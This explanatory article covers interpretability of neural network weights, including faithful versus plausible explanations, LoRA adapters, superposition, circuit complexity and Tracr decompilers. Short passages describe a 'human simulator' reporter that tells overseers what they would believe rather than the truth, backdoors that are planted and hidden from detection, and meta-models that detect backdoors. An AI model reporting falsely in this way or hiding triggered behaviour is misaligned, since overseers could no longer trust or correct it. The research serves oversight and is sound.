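# Explaining neural network weights: why it is hard to translate weights into explanations, and whether a model can explain itself

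## What weights, activations and explanations are

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the network does well on a set of examples. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Anyone with the file that stores them can read each one exactly, but reading them does not reveal what the model has learned. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work this out, often analyse one part of a network at a time, which is slow. As shortcuts, they have also trained a second network to take weights as input and describe them, and asked language models to explain themselves.

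Both shortcuts produce explanations, and we can't judge an explanation without knowing what it is supposed to explain. A network with two neurons is enough to show most of the important issues.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called its bias, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice is ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training also sets the biases, so they count as weights here.

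Take a network with one input x, two neurons in the middle (the "hidden" layer) and one output y:

- h₁ = ReLU(1 · x)
- h₂ = ReLU(−1 · x)
- y = 1 · h₁ + 1 · h₂

Its weights are 1, −1, 1 and 1, and its three biases are zero. Training finds this arrangement too. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of papers on the insides of neural networks, trained a network with three inputs and six hidden neurons to return the absolute value of each input. For each input, the trained network had one "positive side" neuron and one "negative side" neuron, and it added their outputs.

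Running a network on an input is a forward pass, and the numbers that appear along the way are activations.

| | x = 3 | x = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ = ReLU(x) | 3 | 0 |
| h₂ = ReLU(−x) | 0 | 3 |
| y = h₁ + h₂ | 3 | 3 |

Both columns have the same weights but different activations, because activations depend on the input and weights don't.

The sentence "This network returns the absolute value of its input" is true of the weights 1, −1, 1, 1 for every input x. It describes the four weights together and how they are connected. Flipping the sign of the last weight makes the network compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which is just x, even though the other three weights are unchanged. Different weights can also compute the same function. The weights 2, −5, ½ and ⅕ give the absolute value too, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weight by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weight by the same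 factor leaves the output unchanged.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares a neural network to a compiled computer program. The weights correspond to the program's binary code, the architecture to the machine that runs it, and the activations to the contents of memory while it runs. Olah points out that a weight describes how one activation affects another, so nobody can understand the weight without understanding both activations. The −1 above makes sense because we know that x is a number and that h₂ holds its negative side. Large networks come without such labels, and many of their neurons have mixed meanings because a layer can store more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition.

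### Training, fine-tuning and adapters

Training finds weights by making small corrections. Suppose the second weight is −0.8 and the others are already right. For x = −3, the network returns 2.4, but the target is 3. The squared error is 0.36, and its slope with respect to that weight, found by calculus, is 2 · (2.4 − 3) · (−3) = 3.6. A positive slope means that raising the weight would raise the error, so training lowers the weight by a small multiple of the slope. If the multiple is 0.05, the weight moves to −0.98 and the output for x = −3 becomes 2.94. Real training corrects all the weights at once and repeats this over many examples.

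The phrase "absolute value" is never used in training. In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah contrasts training with ordinary software, where people write down a goal, then write source code, and then compile the code into a binary. Training goes from the goal straight to the weights, with nothing like source code in between. For language models, the goal is mainly next-token prediction, which means predicting the next word or part of a word in a piece of text. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that this objective is the one aspect of these systems that people understand well, because people defined it.

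Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on a narrower set of examples. Subtracting each original weight from its fine-tuned value gives the weight difference. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defines it this way, and adding the difference back to the original weights reproduces the fine-tuned model. Suppose fine-tuning changes only our network's second weight, from −1 to −2. The weight difference is then 0, −1, 0, 0, and it doubles the output for negative inputs.

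The difference has that effect on this network, but adding it to the equivalent network with weights 2, −5, ½ and ⅕ raises the output for x = −3 by only a fifth, from 3 to 3.6. So a weight difference has a definite meaning only for a given starting model.

For a large model the weight difference is as big as the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, makes it much smaller. The layers of a language model store their weights in matrices, that is, rectangular tables of numbers, and Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave each original matrix W₀ untouched and train only a change to it, ΔW, which they force into the form

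ΔW = BA.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is far smaller than d and k. For an input x, the layer outputs W₀x + BAx, the old output plus a correction. B starts as all zeros, so at the beginning of training the correction is zero and the model behaves as before.

For example, suppose d = k = 3 and r = 1, with B the column (1, 2, 0) and A the row (2, 0, −1). Their product ΔW has the rows (2, 0, −1), (4, 0, −2) and (0, 0, 0), so six numbers determine all nine entries. On the input (4, 7, 5), the row A gives 2·4 + 0·7 − 1·5 = 3, and the layer's output changes by 3 times B, which is (3, 6, 0). A rank-one adapter thus computes one number from the input and adds a fixed pattern to the output, scaled by that number.

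The change takes only slightly fewer numbers to store in this example, but far fewer in practice. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width that Hu and colleagues give for GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, and a rank-four change to it needs about 98,000. They adapted only some of the matrices at that rank, which cut the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The stored pair of thin matrices is called the adapter. One can add BA to W₀ to use the adapter and subtract it later.

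Adapters are attractive to anyone who wants to read weights, because they are small and contain only what changed. But a single update can be split into B and A in infinitely many ways. For example, B = (2, 4, 0) with A = (1, 0, −½) yields exactly the same ΔW as the pair above. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an adapter's effect can be read from its weights without running the model. It treats this ambiguity as a key obstacle and addresses it by first converting every adapter to one standard form.

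### Behaviour, algorithm and mechanism

"What does this network do?" has more than one correct answer, because one can describe its behaviour, its algorithm or its mechanism. The behaviour of the two-neuron network (what it outputs for each input) is to return the absolute value. Its algorithm (the steps it follows) is to separate the positive part of the input from the negative part, flip the sign of the negative part, and add the two. Its mechanism (which parts of the network carry out which steps) is that h₁ carries the positive part, h₂ carries the flipped negative part, and the two output weights do the adding.

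Two systems can be the same at one level and different at another. A program that squares its input and takes the positive square root behaves the same way as our network but uses a different algorithm. Swapping the network's two neurons, along with their weights, keeps the algorithm but changes the mechanism.

The division resembles one the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 for minds and machines, which Ku and colleagues apply to language models. Marr's top level differs slightly from plain behaviour because it concerns the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. His example was a cash register. Shoppers expect the order of the items not to affect the total, and from this we can infer that the machine's task is arithmetic, but not how it adds.

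An easy way to describe any network's algorithm is to list the steps of its forward pass: multiply by these numbers, set negatives to zero, multiply again, add. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that without interpretation, this is all one can say about a trained network. Such a description is accurate but useless for a network with 175 billion weights. An explanation has to leave things out, which raises the question of whether what remains is true.

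### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. Suppose someone says that the two-neuron network squares its input and takes the square root. Most readers would find this plausible, and it predicts every output correctly, because √(x²) equals |x| for every x. But it is unfaithful as an account of the algorithm, because nothing in the network squares anything.

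This small case also challenges an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found in many tests of faithfulness, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Comparing an explanation's predictions with the model's behaviour can show that the explanation is wrong, but a match doesn't establish that it describes the model's internal steps correctly.

The problem also arises in practice with saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over a picture to show which parts of it mattered to an image classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested several ways of making them by replacing the classifier's trained weights with random ones. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that shows what it learned should change. For some of the methods, the maps did not change, even though they looked sensible. It is less settled which methods should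 be considered failures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images and the task, and one method that had failed, guided backpropagation, passed a modified version of the test. The later paper does not dispute the principle that a map cannot explain what the weights do if it would look the same whatever the weights were.

A high automatic score does not by itself show that an explanation has captured anything the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied a standard tool, which splits a language model's activations into simpler components, to trained models and to models with random weights. In many settings, the automatic scores for explanations of those components were similar for both.

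Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but wrong account of how the model reached it. Asking people whether an explanation seems right measures its plausibility rather than its faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists usefulness as a separate quality, and a useful explanation can also be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions without reflecting how the model reached its predictions.

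The remaining way to check an explanation is to compare it with a ground truth, something known independently. For two neurons, we can work out the ground truth by arithmetic. For large networks, hardly anyone has sets of weights paired with correct explanations. A language model's own statement about why it answered as it did (a self-explanation) may also be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that every explanation simplifies, so strict faithfulness is probably unattainable. They suggest asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough to use for a given model and range of inputs.

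### Why look at the weights at all

Testing a model is indispensable, but it can't fully replace explaining the model, because tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. Ku and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, counted the letters in a list. It was correct 97% of the time when the list had 30 letters but only 17% of the time when it had 29, presumably because 30 is the more common number in ordinary text. Someone who tested only lists of 30 would have concluded that GPT-4 could count letters.

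Now add a third neuron to the small network, h₃ = ReLU(x − 1000), with an output weight of −1. For every input up to 1,000, this neuron outputs zero and the network still returns the absolute value. For every input above 1,000, the network returns 1,000. A million tests between −1,000 and 1,000 would all give the right answer, but the bias of −1000 is visible in the list of weights. Atkinson (2024) observes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that, in larger networks too, the weights and architecture together fully specify behaviour on all possible inputs, and that methods that rely on a particular set of data can miss behaviour that only rare inputs trigger. Olah points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their size, whereas the weights are a finite description of what the network does with all of them. Atkinson sees weights as a complement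 to activations and calls it foolish to throw away the information in activations. Olah doesn't conclude that one should look at weights alone either.

All the information is there, but it is hard to extract. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published a collection of networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, the largest with 1,408 weights. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents them as hard test cases for understanding a network completely, and the researchers who made them do not think the field is close to doing so. According to 4o4 AI's *AlgZoo*, a summary of the release, the largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

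## Why mapping weights to explanations is hard

If a network with 1,408 weights is too large to explain by hand, one option is to train another network, a weight reader, to explain it. Translation software learns from sentences paired with their translations, and a weight reader could in principle learn the same way from weights paired with correct explanations. Hardly any such pairs exist, and several problems would remain even if there were many.

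### The missing pairs

Supervised training, or learning from inputs with known answers, needs many examples even for simple tasks. Atkinson trained 60,000 small image classifiers for a weight reader that only had to name which of 1,000 kinds of object each classifier recognised. In a second test, a reader had to identify which of two text patterns each tiny network was trained on, and it needed more than 100,000 networks to do this well. An explanation contains far more information than a choice between two patterns, so a real weight reader would probably need more than tens of thousands of pairs of weights and explanations.

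Almost no trained network has a full description that somebody has checked. One exception is a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) trained on modular addition, and analysing it took weeks. At three weeks per network, one person would need more than 500 years to analyse 10,000 networks.

The remaining option, automatic labelling, requires a program that writes correct explanations for arbitrary trained networks, which is what the weight reader is supposed to be. We can't produce the training set without a program that would make training a reader unnecessary. Atkinson describes the same tension for single properties, because anyone who already knew the ground truth for a property would have no use for a model that predicts it.

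The problem isn't entirely circular, though, because a weight reader could learn from networks whose explanations are easy to obtain and then be used on others. Software for reading X-rays was useful in this way. It learned from scans that doctors had labelled at great expense, then worked on scans that nobody had labelled. But the networks with easily obtained explanations differ from the ones people want explained far more than one X-ray differs from another. Atkinson says that researchers currently have to hope a weight reader will generalise from one kind of network to the other, and that cleverer approaches would help.

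### What researchers use instead

One way to get weights with known explanations is to start with the explanation and make the weights from it. Tracr, a compiler, turns short programs into the weights of transformers that run them. Researchers can generate random programs, compile them and pair each one with its weights, so each explanation is correct by construction. But compiled weights are sparse and neatly arranged, unlike the weights of trained networks, which look noisy, almost random.

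Planting a behaviour through ordinary training gives more natural weights. iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights*, a set of informal notes, proposes training many models to answer according to randomly generated flow charts, then training a reader to recover the flow charts from the weights. However, the researcher knows for certain only the behaviour that each model was trained towards. The model may reach the flow chart's answers by different steps, and it may not follow the flow chart at all on inputs unlike those in training.

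The same notes suggest taking labels from other interpretability methods, such as linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's activations. A reader could be trained to predict the probes' results from the weights alone. But it would learn to reproduce the probes' mistakes, and its training would cover only the properties the probes were built to detect.

Training can also work without labels. One model turns the weights or activations into a description, a second model rebuilds the original from the description, and training rewards the pair for a close match. A description that allows a good reconstruction must contain a lot of information about the original, but this objective doesn't require the words to have their usual meanings. The two models could use "owl" as a code for a large third weight without making the reconstruction any worse.

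### Labels that people write

Human labels also pose a problem, which *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) analyzes in a related case. Its example is a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after a sequence of actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks fine whatever is really happening. The model may represent the tampering internally even though the picture it predicts looks normal.

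To get at that information, one could train a second model, the reporter, to answer questions from the predictor's internal state, such as whether the diamond that the cameras are watching is still there. People supply the training answers, in situations simple enough for them to judge correctly. But two very different reporters would answer every training question correctly. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises the difference between a "direct translator", which faithfully reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. Their answers agree wherever the human judge is right. If a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera to hide the theft, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

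More training questions of the same kind won't separate a reporter that translates directly from one that simulates a human, because that would take a correct answer in a case that fools the people writing the answers. Rewarding some other property of the answers doesn't easily solve the problem either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers depend sensitively on the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator might look only at the predicted picture. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a possible world that fits the picture. Its answers vary with the state but don't report what the state represents. If simulating a human is much simpler than translating directly, this method is also simpler than direct translation.

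Weight readers face the same ambiguity. The earlier network with the extra neuron ReLU(x − 1000) departs from the absolute value only above 1,000, so a labeller who tests it between −1,000 and 1,000 writes "absolute value". A reader trained on many such labels scores best by predicting what the labeller would write, so it learns to ignore the bias of −1000, the one thing it could have found that the tests missed. Discarding the wrong labels doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the labeller's conclusion is correct for every network that remains. On those networks, a reader that has learned to predict the labeller's conclusion can be indistinguishable from one that has learned to work out what the network computes.

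Compiled programs avoid this particular problem, because the label comes from the program and nobody has to judge the network.

### Different numbers for the same function

Even with a million correct pairs, the reader would still have to learn that very different lists of weights can have the same correct explanation. The two-neuron network for the absolute value shows how serious this problem is. Its biases are zero, and its weights are listed below in the usual order, first the two going into the hidden neurons and then the two coming out.

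| Weights | What the network computes |
|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | absolute value of x |
| −1, 1, 1, 1 | absolute value of x |
| −5, 2, ⅕, ½ | absolute value of x |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | always 0 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | x itself |

Swapping the two neurons gives the second row, and rescaling them as well gives the third. The fourth row is halfway between the first two, which are both correct, but it does nothing. The fifth row computes a different function from the first, yet it is closer to the first row (a distance of 2) than the second row is (about 2.8). A reader that treats weights like pixels, assuming that similar numbers suggest similar meanings, will misjudge these networks.

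Two neurons can be ordered in two ways, and ten in 3,628,800. A layer of 4,096 neurons can be ordered in 4,096! ways, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 4,096, which is about 10 to the power 13,000. Each layer can be reordered independently, so 32 such layers give more than 10 to the power 416,000 versions of the same network, before counting any rescaling.

Adapters have a more flexible version of the problem. For any invertible matrix G with r rows and columns, the weight change ΔW is

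BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A).

Take a rank-two adapter, where B has columns b₁ and b₂ and A has rows a₁ and a₂, so that ΔW = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂. Replacing b₂ with b₁ + b₂, and a₁ with a₁ − a₂, gives

b₁(a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ + b₂)a₂ = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂.

The two components are now mixed together, but the sum hasn't changed because no step between A and B sets negative values to zero. Ordinary ReLU neurons generally don't allow such mixing, because each neuron sets its own negative values to zero before the next layer adds them up.

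The first of three remedies is to give the reader an architecture whose output cannot depend on the arbitrary choice. Atkinson describes two versions for reordered neurons. Graph neural networks treat the network being read as a diagram of connected points, which have no order. They are elegant but slow and need a lot of memory. Other designs reuse the reader's own weights in a pattern that respects reordering, which is more efficient but takes careful work for each new type of network to be read. For adapters, Han and colleagues cite GLNet, a reader whose layers respect every choice of G, but object that this strictly limits the rest of its architecture.

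Augmentation is a cruder method that trains the reader on reordered copies of each network, all with the original's label, so that it learns that order is irrelevant. Atkinson added up to 400 copies per network, and the share of classifiers whose object was among the reader's ten best guesses rose from 47% to 86.2%. Four hundred copies cover only a tiny fraction of the possible orderings, so the reader must have generalised from them.

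Finally, one can convert each set of weights to a standard, or canonical, form before giving it to the reader. Han and colleagues do this for adapters with the singular value decomposition, which writes ΔW as a sum of terms σuv. In each term, v is an input pattern, u is an output pattern, and the number σ is the term's strength. Both patterns have length one and are at right angles to the corresponding patterns in the other terms. In the earlier rank-one adapter, B = (1, 2, 0) and A = (2, 0, −1) both have length √5, so σ = √5 · √5 = 5. The equivalent pair B = (2, 4, 0) and A = (1, 0, −½) has lengths 2√5 and √5/2, so σ is again 5. Dividing each vector by its length gives the same u and v for both pairs.

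Computing this decomposition from the full ΔW would be wasteful for a large model. Han and colleagues first apply a QR decomposition, which splits each thin matrix into perpendicular directions and a small square matrix. The original decomposition then needs only an r-by-r matrix, which has 16 entries for a rank-four adapter. The result is still not unique, because flipping the signs of u and v together changes nothing, and terms with exactly equal strengths can still be mixed. A fixed convention determines the signs.

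These remedies work on networks that are equivalent but whose weights look different. Two language models trained separately aren't equivalent in this way, and iter.ca expects their weights to have much less common structure than a single model's activations do, and probably to represent the same concepts differently. A model's weights are also too numerous for a copy of the model to read at once. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion weights, can take in 131,072 tokens at once. With one weight in each token position, 0.0016% of its weights would fit. Packing 4,096 weights into each position, as many numbers as the model uses internally to represent a token, raises this to 6.71%.

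### Neurons with several meanings

Superposition is harder to undo than symmetries, which have a known structure that one can remove. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a direction in the network's activations that represents something, such as a topic.

Suppose a layer with two neurons has to keep track of three features of a text: whether it is about cats, whether it is in Latin, and whether it is a recipe. Cats switch on neuron 1, Latin switches on neuron 2, and recipes switch on both. Three neurons in the next layer can then recover the features:

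| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cats: ReLU(n₁ − n₂) | Latin: ReLU(n₂ − n₁) | Recipe: ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about cats | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| in Latin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a recipe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| in Latin, about cats | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The arrangement fails in the last row, where a Latin text about cats produces the same activations as a recipe. If such texts are rare, the error has little effect on overall performance, and the network has fitted three features into two neurons.

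Neuron 1 therefore has no single meaning, since it responds to both cats and recipes. Its weights to the cat neuron and the recipe neuron are both +1. Those two neurons differ in their weight from neuron 2, which is −1 for one and +1 for the other, so understanding one connection here takes two weights and a bias. In a layer with thousands of neurons, a feature may be spread over very many of them, and neither sorting nor rescaling the neurons will separate it from other features. We first have to find the right directions. In this example, three of the infinitely many directions in the plane matter, and they are much easier to find if we know how the layer responds to actual texts.

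A reader trained on compiled networks gets no practice at any of this, because the compiler stores its variables without overlap.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Incompatible accounts of a network's algorithm, or of which parts of the network carry it out, can pass the same tests. This calls into question our assumption so far that each network has one correct explanation.

The following network takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and answers yes if exactly one of them is 1. It has four hidden neurons:

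- h₁ = ReLU(a − b)
- h₂ = ReLU(b − a)
- h₃ = ReLU(a + b)
- h₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

Its output is y = ½h₁ + ½h₂ + ½h₃ − h₄, and a value of y greater than ¼ counts as yes. A common test of a proposed circuit (a set of connected parts that does a particular job) is to delete everything else and check that the behaviour remains.

| a, b | y, whole network | y, only h₁ and h₂ | y, only h₃ and h₄ | Answer in all three cases |
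|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0, 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | yes |
| 1, 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

Both circuits give the correct output on every possible input, and each fails if any of its neurons is removed. They share no neurons and use different algorithms. The first takes the absolute difference of a and b, while the second counts the ones and cancels the count when it reaches two. Someone who found either circuit could reasonably claim that it is how the network works.

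Even when people agree on the circuit, its explanation remains ambiguous. When a and b are 0 or 1, h₁ subtracts b from a and sets negative results to 0, which also computes the logical statement "a and not b". The descriptions "takes the absolute difference" and "checks whether a holds without b, or b without a" therefore both fit every neuron on every permitted input. They would differ only on an input such as 0.7, where the arithmetic still works but the logical statement has no meaning.

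The example was built to contain two complete mechanisms side by side. We could require an explanation to account for every neuron, in which case the only answer to where the computation happens is that the network uses both mechanisms and averages them. But this requirement makes explanations longer, and for a large network it would rule out most explanations people can give. Redundancy also occurs in trained networks, and researchers look for it because a second circuit may take over when the first one breaks. In networks trained on modular addition, they have found two different algorithms for the same task.

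When several explanations of the same weights are acceptable, a weight reader's training set must include a convention for which one to use as the label. Otherwise the reader is marked wrong for answers that no test could show to be incorrect.

### Questions that take too long to answer

Some questions about a network have one definite answer that may be impractical to compute. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved this for several kinds of explanation in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. Their example is an automatic system that rejects papers for a journal. A rejected author might want to know the smallest change that would have got the paper accepted, or the shortest sufficient reason for the rejection. A sufficient reason is a set of facts that guarantees rejection regardless of the rest of the paper, such as "more than 10 pages and a font size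 below 11 points". A third question is how many papers with a given property the system accepts.

The theorems assume ReLU networks in which each input value is 0 or 1 and the output is yes or no. The questions concern a single input, fully or partly specified, not the network as a whole. Barceló and colleagues compared these networks with decision trees and with perceptrons, which are networks without a hidden layer.

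| Question | Perceptron | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the answer? | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | easy | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this proposed reason really sufficient? | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing inputs give yes? | #P-complete | easy | #P-complete |

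A question is "easy" if some method can answer it in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows only moderately with the size of the model. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works for every case of an NP-complete question, and most computer scientists think none exists. The same is true of coNP-complete questions, where a single counterexample proves the answer is no. The classes Σ₂ᵖ and #P are believed to be harder still. Trying every possibility is impractical, because 300 yes-or-no inputs have about 10 to the power 90 combinations.

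The difficulty arises because ReLU networks can represent logical formulas. ReLU(1 − a) computes "not a", ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b", and any logical formula can be turned into a network by combining these two operations. A fast method for counting the inputs that make a network output yes would therefore also count the solutions of any logical formula.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked the corresponding questions about a network's internals. They define a circuit as a subset of the neurons, and their theorems apply to multilayer perceptrons, networks made only of layers like those above. Finding a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output on one input is NP-complete. Requiring it to do so on all inputs makes the problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete. It is also hard to find a small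 set of neurons whose removal changes the output, or one whose activations can be replaced to produce a chosen output. The difficulty remains even in shallow networks, and for the smallest such circuits Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out five kinds of efficient approximation.

Some questions about circuits are easier to answer. For a given input, one can quickly find a circuit that works and identify one neuron it needs. The method is to delete neurons one by one. The whole network works and the empty one doesn't, so some deletion must break it, and the circuit just before that deletion works but needs the deleted neuron. This doesn't guarantee that the circuit needs its other neurons.

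For example, suppose we go through the neurons of the four-neuron network once, deleting each one if all four answers stay right without it. Going in the order h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ leaves h₃ and h₄. The reverse order leaves h₁, h₂ and h₄, although h₄ is no longer needed once h₃ is gone. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a well-known automatic method for finding circuits also removes one component at a time, and they think this explains why such methods find circuits that are useful but often not minimal. The gap between one input and all inputs also explains how a circuit can look faithful on test cases and then fail on other inputs.

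These results all concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast and correct for every network, but leave open whether trained networks are as hard to explain as the worst ones. Training is also hard in the worst case, yet often feasible in practice. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 theorem by Blum and Rivest that, for a network with two hidden units and one output unit, deciding whether any weights classify a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete. The paper adds that this doesn't make every practical case hard, and people routinely train networks with billions of weights. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their results have the same limitation and call for a finer analysis of what makes particular models hard to interpret. Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks might have structure that makes the problem easier, but they think the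 evidence so far is against this. They also note that their one-input circuit problem can be translated into a standard logic problem for which good practical solvers exist.

The comparison with training is encouraging only up to a point, because explanations are harder to check. Running a network on fresh examples takes little compute and shows whether training succeeded. But checking whether a proposed reason is sufficient for a ReLU network's output is coNP-complete. Random tests can miss behaviour on rare inputs, including behaviour that someone planted deliberately. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some constructions hide such behaviour from every efficient detection method.

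### Structure that may be noise

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) suggests that some of the structure in a network's weights that affects behaviour may contain nothing worth putting into words, contrary to the assumption behind everything above.

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait between models through data that seem unrelated to it. Researchers make a language model prefer owls, for instance by instructing it to. This "teacher" then produces lists of numbers, and the researchers remove any response that isn't just numbers in the requested format. They train a "student", which starts as a copy of the original model, on the remaining lists, and it comes to prefer owls too. The lists might reflect meaningful associations. For example, a model that likes cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Alternatively,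 the link between owls and certain numbers might be an accident of the original model's weights, and the student would share that link because it started with the same weights.

Hadley and Gultepe tried to determine whether meaningful or accidental associations carry the trait. They added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy copy for teacher and student. Noise should weaken the transfer if meaningful associations carry the trait, because it obscures them, and strengthen it if accidental ones do, because it creates more of them. Over ten repetitions with different noise, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B.

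They conclude that if the relevant structure is noise, it may have no explanation shorter than itself. A thousand digits of a repeating pattern can be described in a line, but the only exact description of a thousand random digits is the full list. A weight reader could show that a model's weights link owls to certain numbers, and perhaps list the links, but there might be no further reason for them.

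The evidence is suggestive, but Hadley and Gultepe studied only two fairly small models, generally with eight animals each, and ran only one version of the noise test. They say that the relationship may not be causal and that noise may not be the driving factor in the models before more noise was added. The result also concerns a side effect of training on another model's output, and it doesn't imply that a model's main abilities depend on accidents of this kind.

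## Reading small networks whose program is known

Researchers can use the compiler Tracr to make hundreds of thousands of networks whose exact programs are known, then train a weight reader on them. They can also train thousands of small networks on chosen tasks and label each one with its task, though this label is less exact than a program. Weight readers have learned from both kinds of data, but only on networks with at most about a million weights.

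### From a program to weights

Tracr takes programs written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language whose instructions mirror the parts of a transformer. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in a sequence. Attention layers carry information between tokens by adding to each token's list a weighted average of information from other positions. MLP layers change each token's list separately, with neurons like those in the two-neuron network. RASP's elementwise operations correspond to MLP layers, and its select and aggregate instructions together correspond to attention.

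The main example in *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each x with a 1. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. On the input "xacx" this gives:

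| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | ½ | ⅓ | ½ |

Tracr first represents the program as a graph with one node per operation and works out which values each operation could produce. The number of possible values is finite because the vocabulary and input length are limited. Tracr then translates each operation into an attention or MLP block from a handmade library and assigns the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on. Finally, it gives every variable its own places in each token's list of numbers and writes out the matrices. For the program above, each list has 14 numbers. Twelve describe the input, one holds is_x and one holds the answer. One MLP layer fills in is_x, and one attention head averages it. Anyone who knows which place holds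 which variable can follow the whole computation.

A four-line program can sort a list of numbers if none occurs twice. For each number, it counts how many of the others are smaller and moves the number to that position, counting from 0. For 30, 10, 20 the counts are 2, 0 and 1, so the output is 10, 20, 30.

### Decompiling with a trained reader

In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* (2023), Langosco and colleagues trained a reader on about 4,000 small image classifiers. Some contained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular pattern in the input. The reader detected backdoors with over 99% accuracy when the pattern was of the kind used in training, and had some success with other kinds. Atkinson reports that Langosco and colleagues also trained readers to turn compiled transformers back into RASP.

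That second task needs many programs. *TracrBench* (2024) uses large language models to write them, because writing them by hand is slow, but the decompiling experiments generated theirs at random. In *Inverse Tracr*, a master's thesis that Langosco supervised, Baker (2023) trained a decompiler with 774 million weights on about 900,000 compiled programs. It predicted 73% of the tokens in new programs correctly but fewer than 1% of whole programs, since one wrong token makes the whole program wrong. Its most common difficulty was with operations that the compiler had merged into the same layer, because the weights then no longer show clearly that there was more than one operation.

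Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, recovered far more whole programs. Their program generator starts with a pool of two variables, the tokens and their positions. It picks one of five RASP functions at random, favouring those common in handwritten programs, fills in the function's inputs from the pool, and adds the output to the pool. After a while it begins to remove variables once it has used them. Functions typically take several inputs and give one output, so the pool shrinks until only one variable is left, which is the program's result. Thurnherr and Riesen discarded programs that Tracr couldn't compile correctly or took minutes to compile. They kept about 533,000 programs, each 5 to 12 lines long, with their compiled weights.

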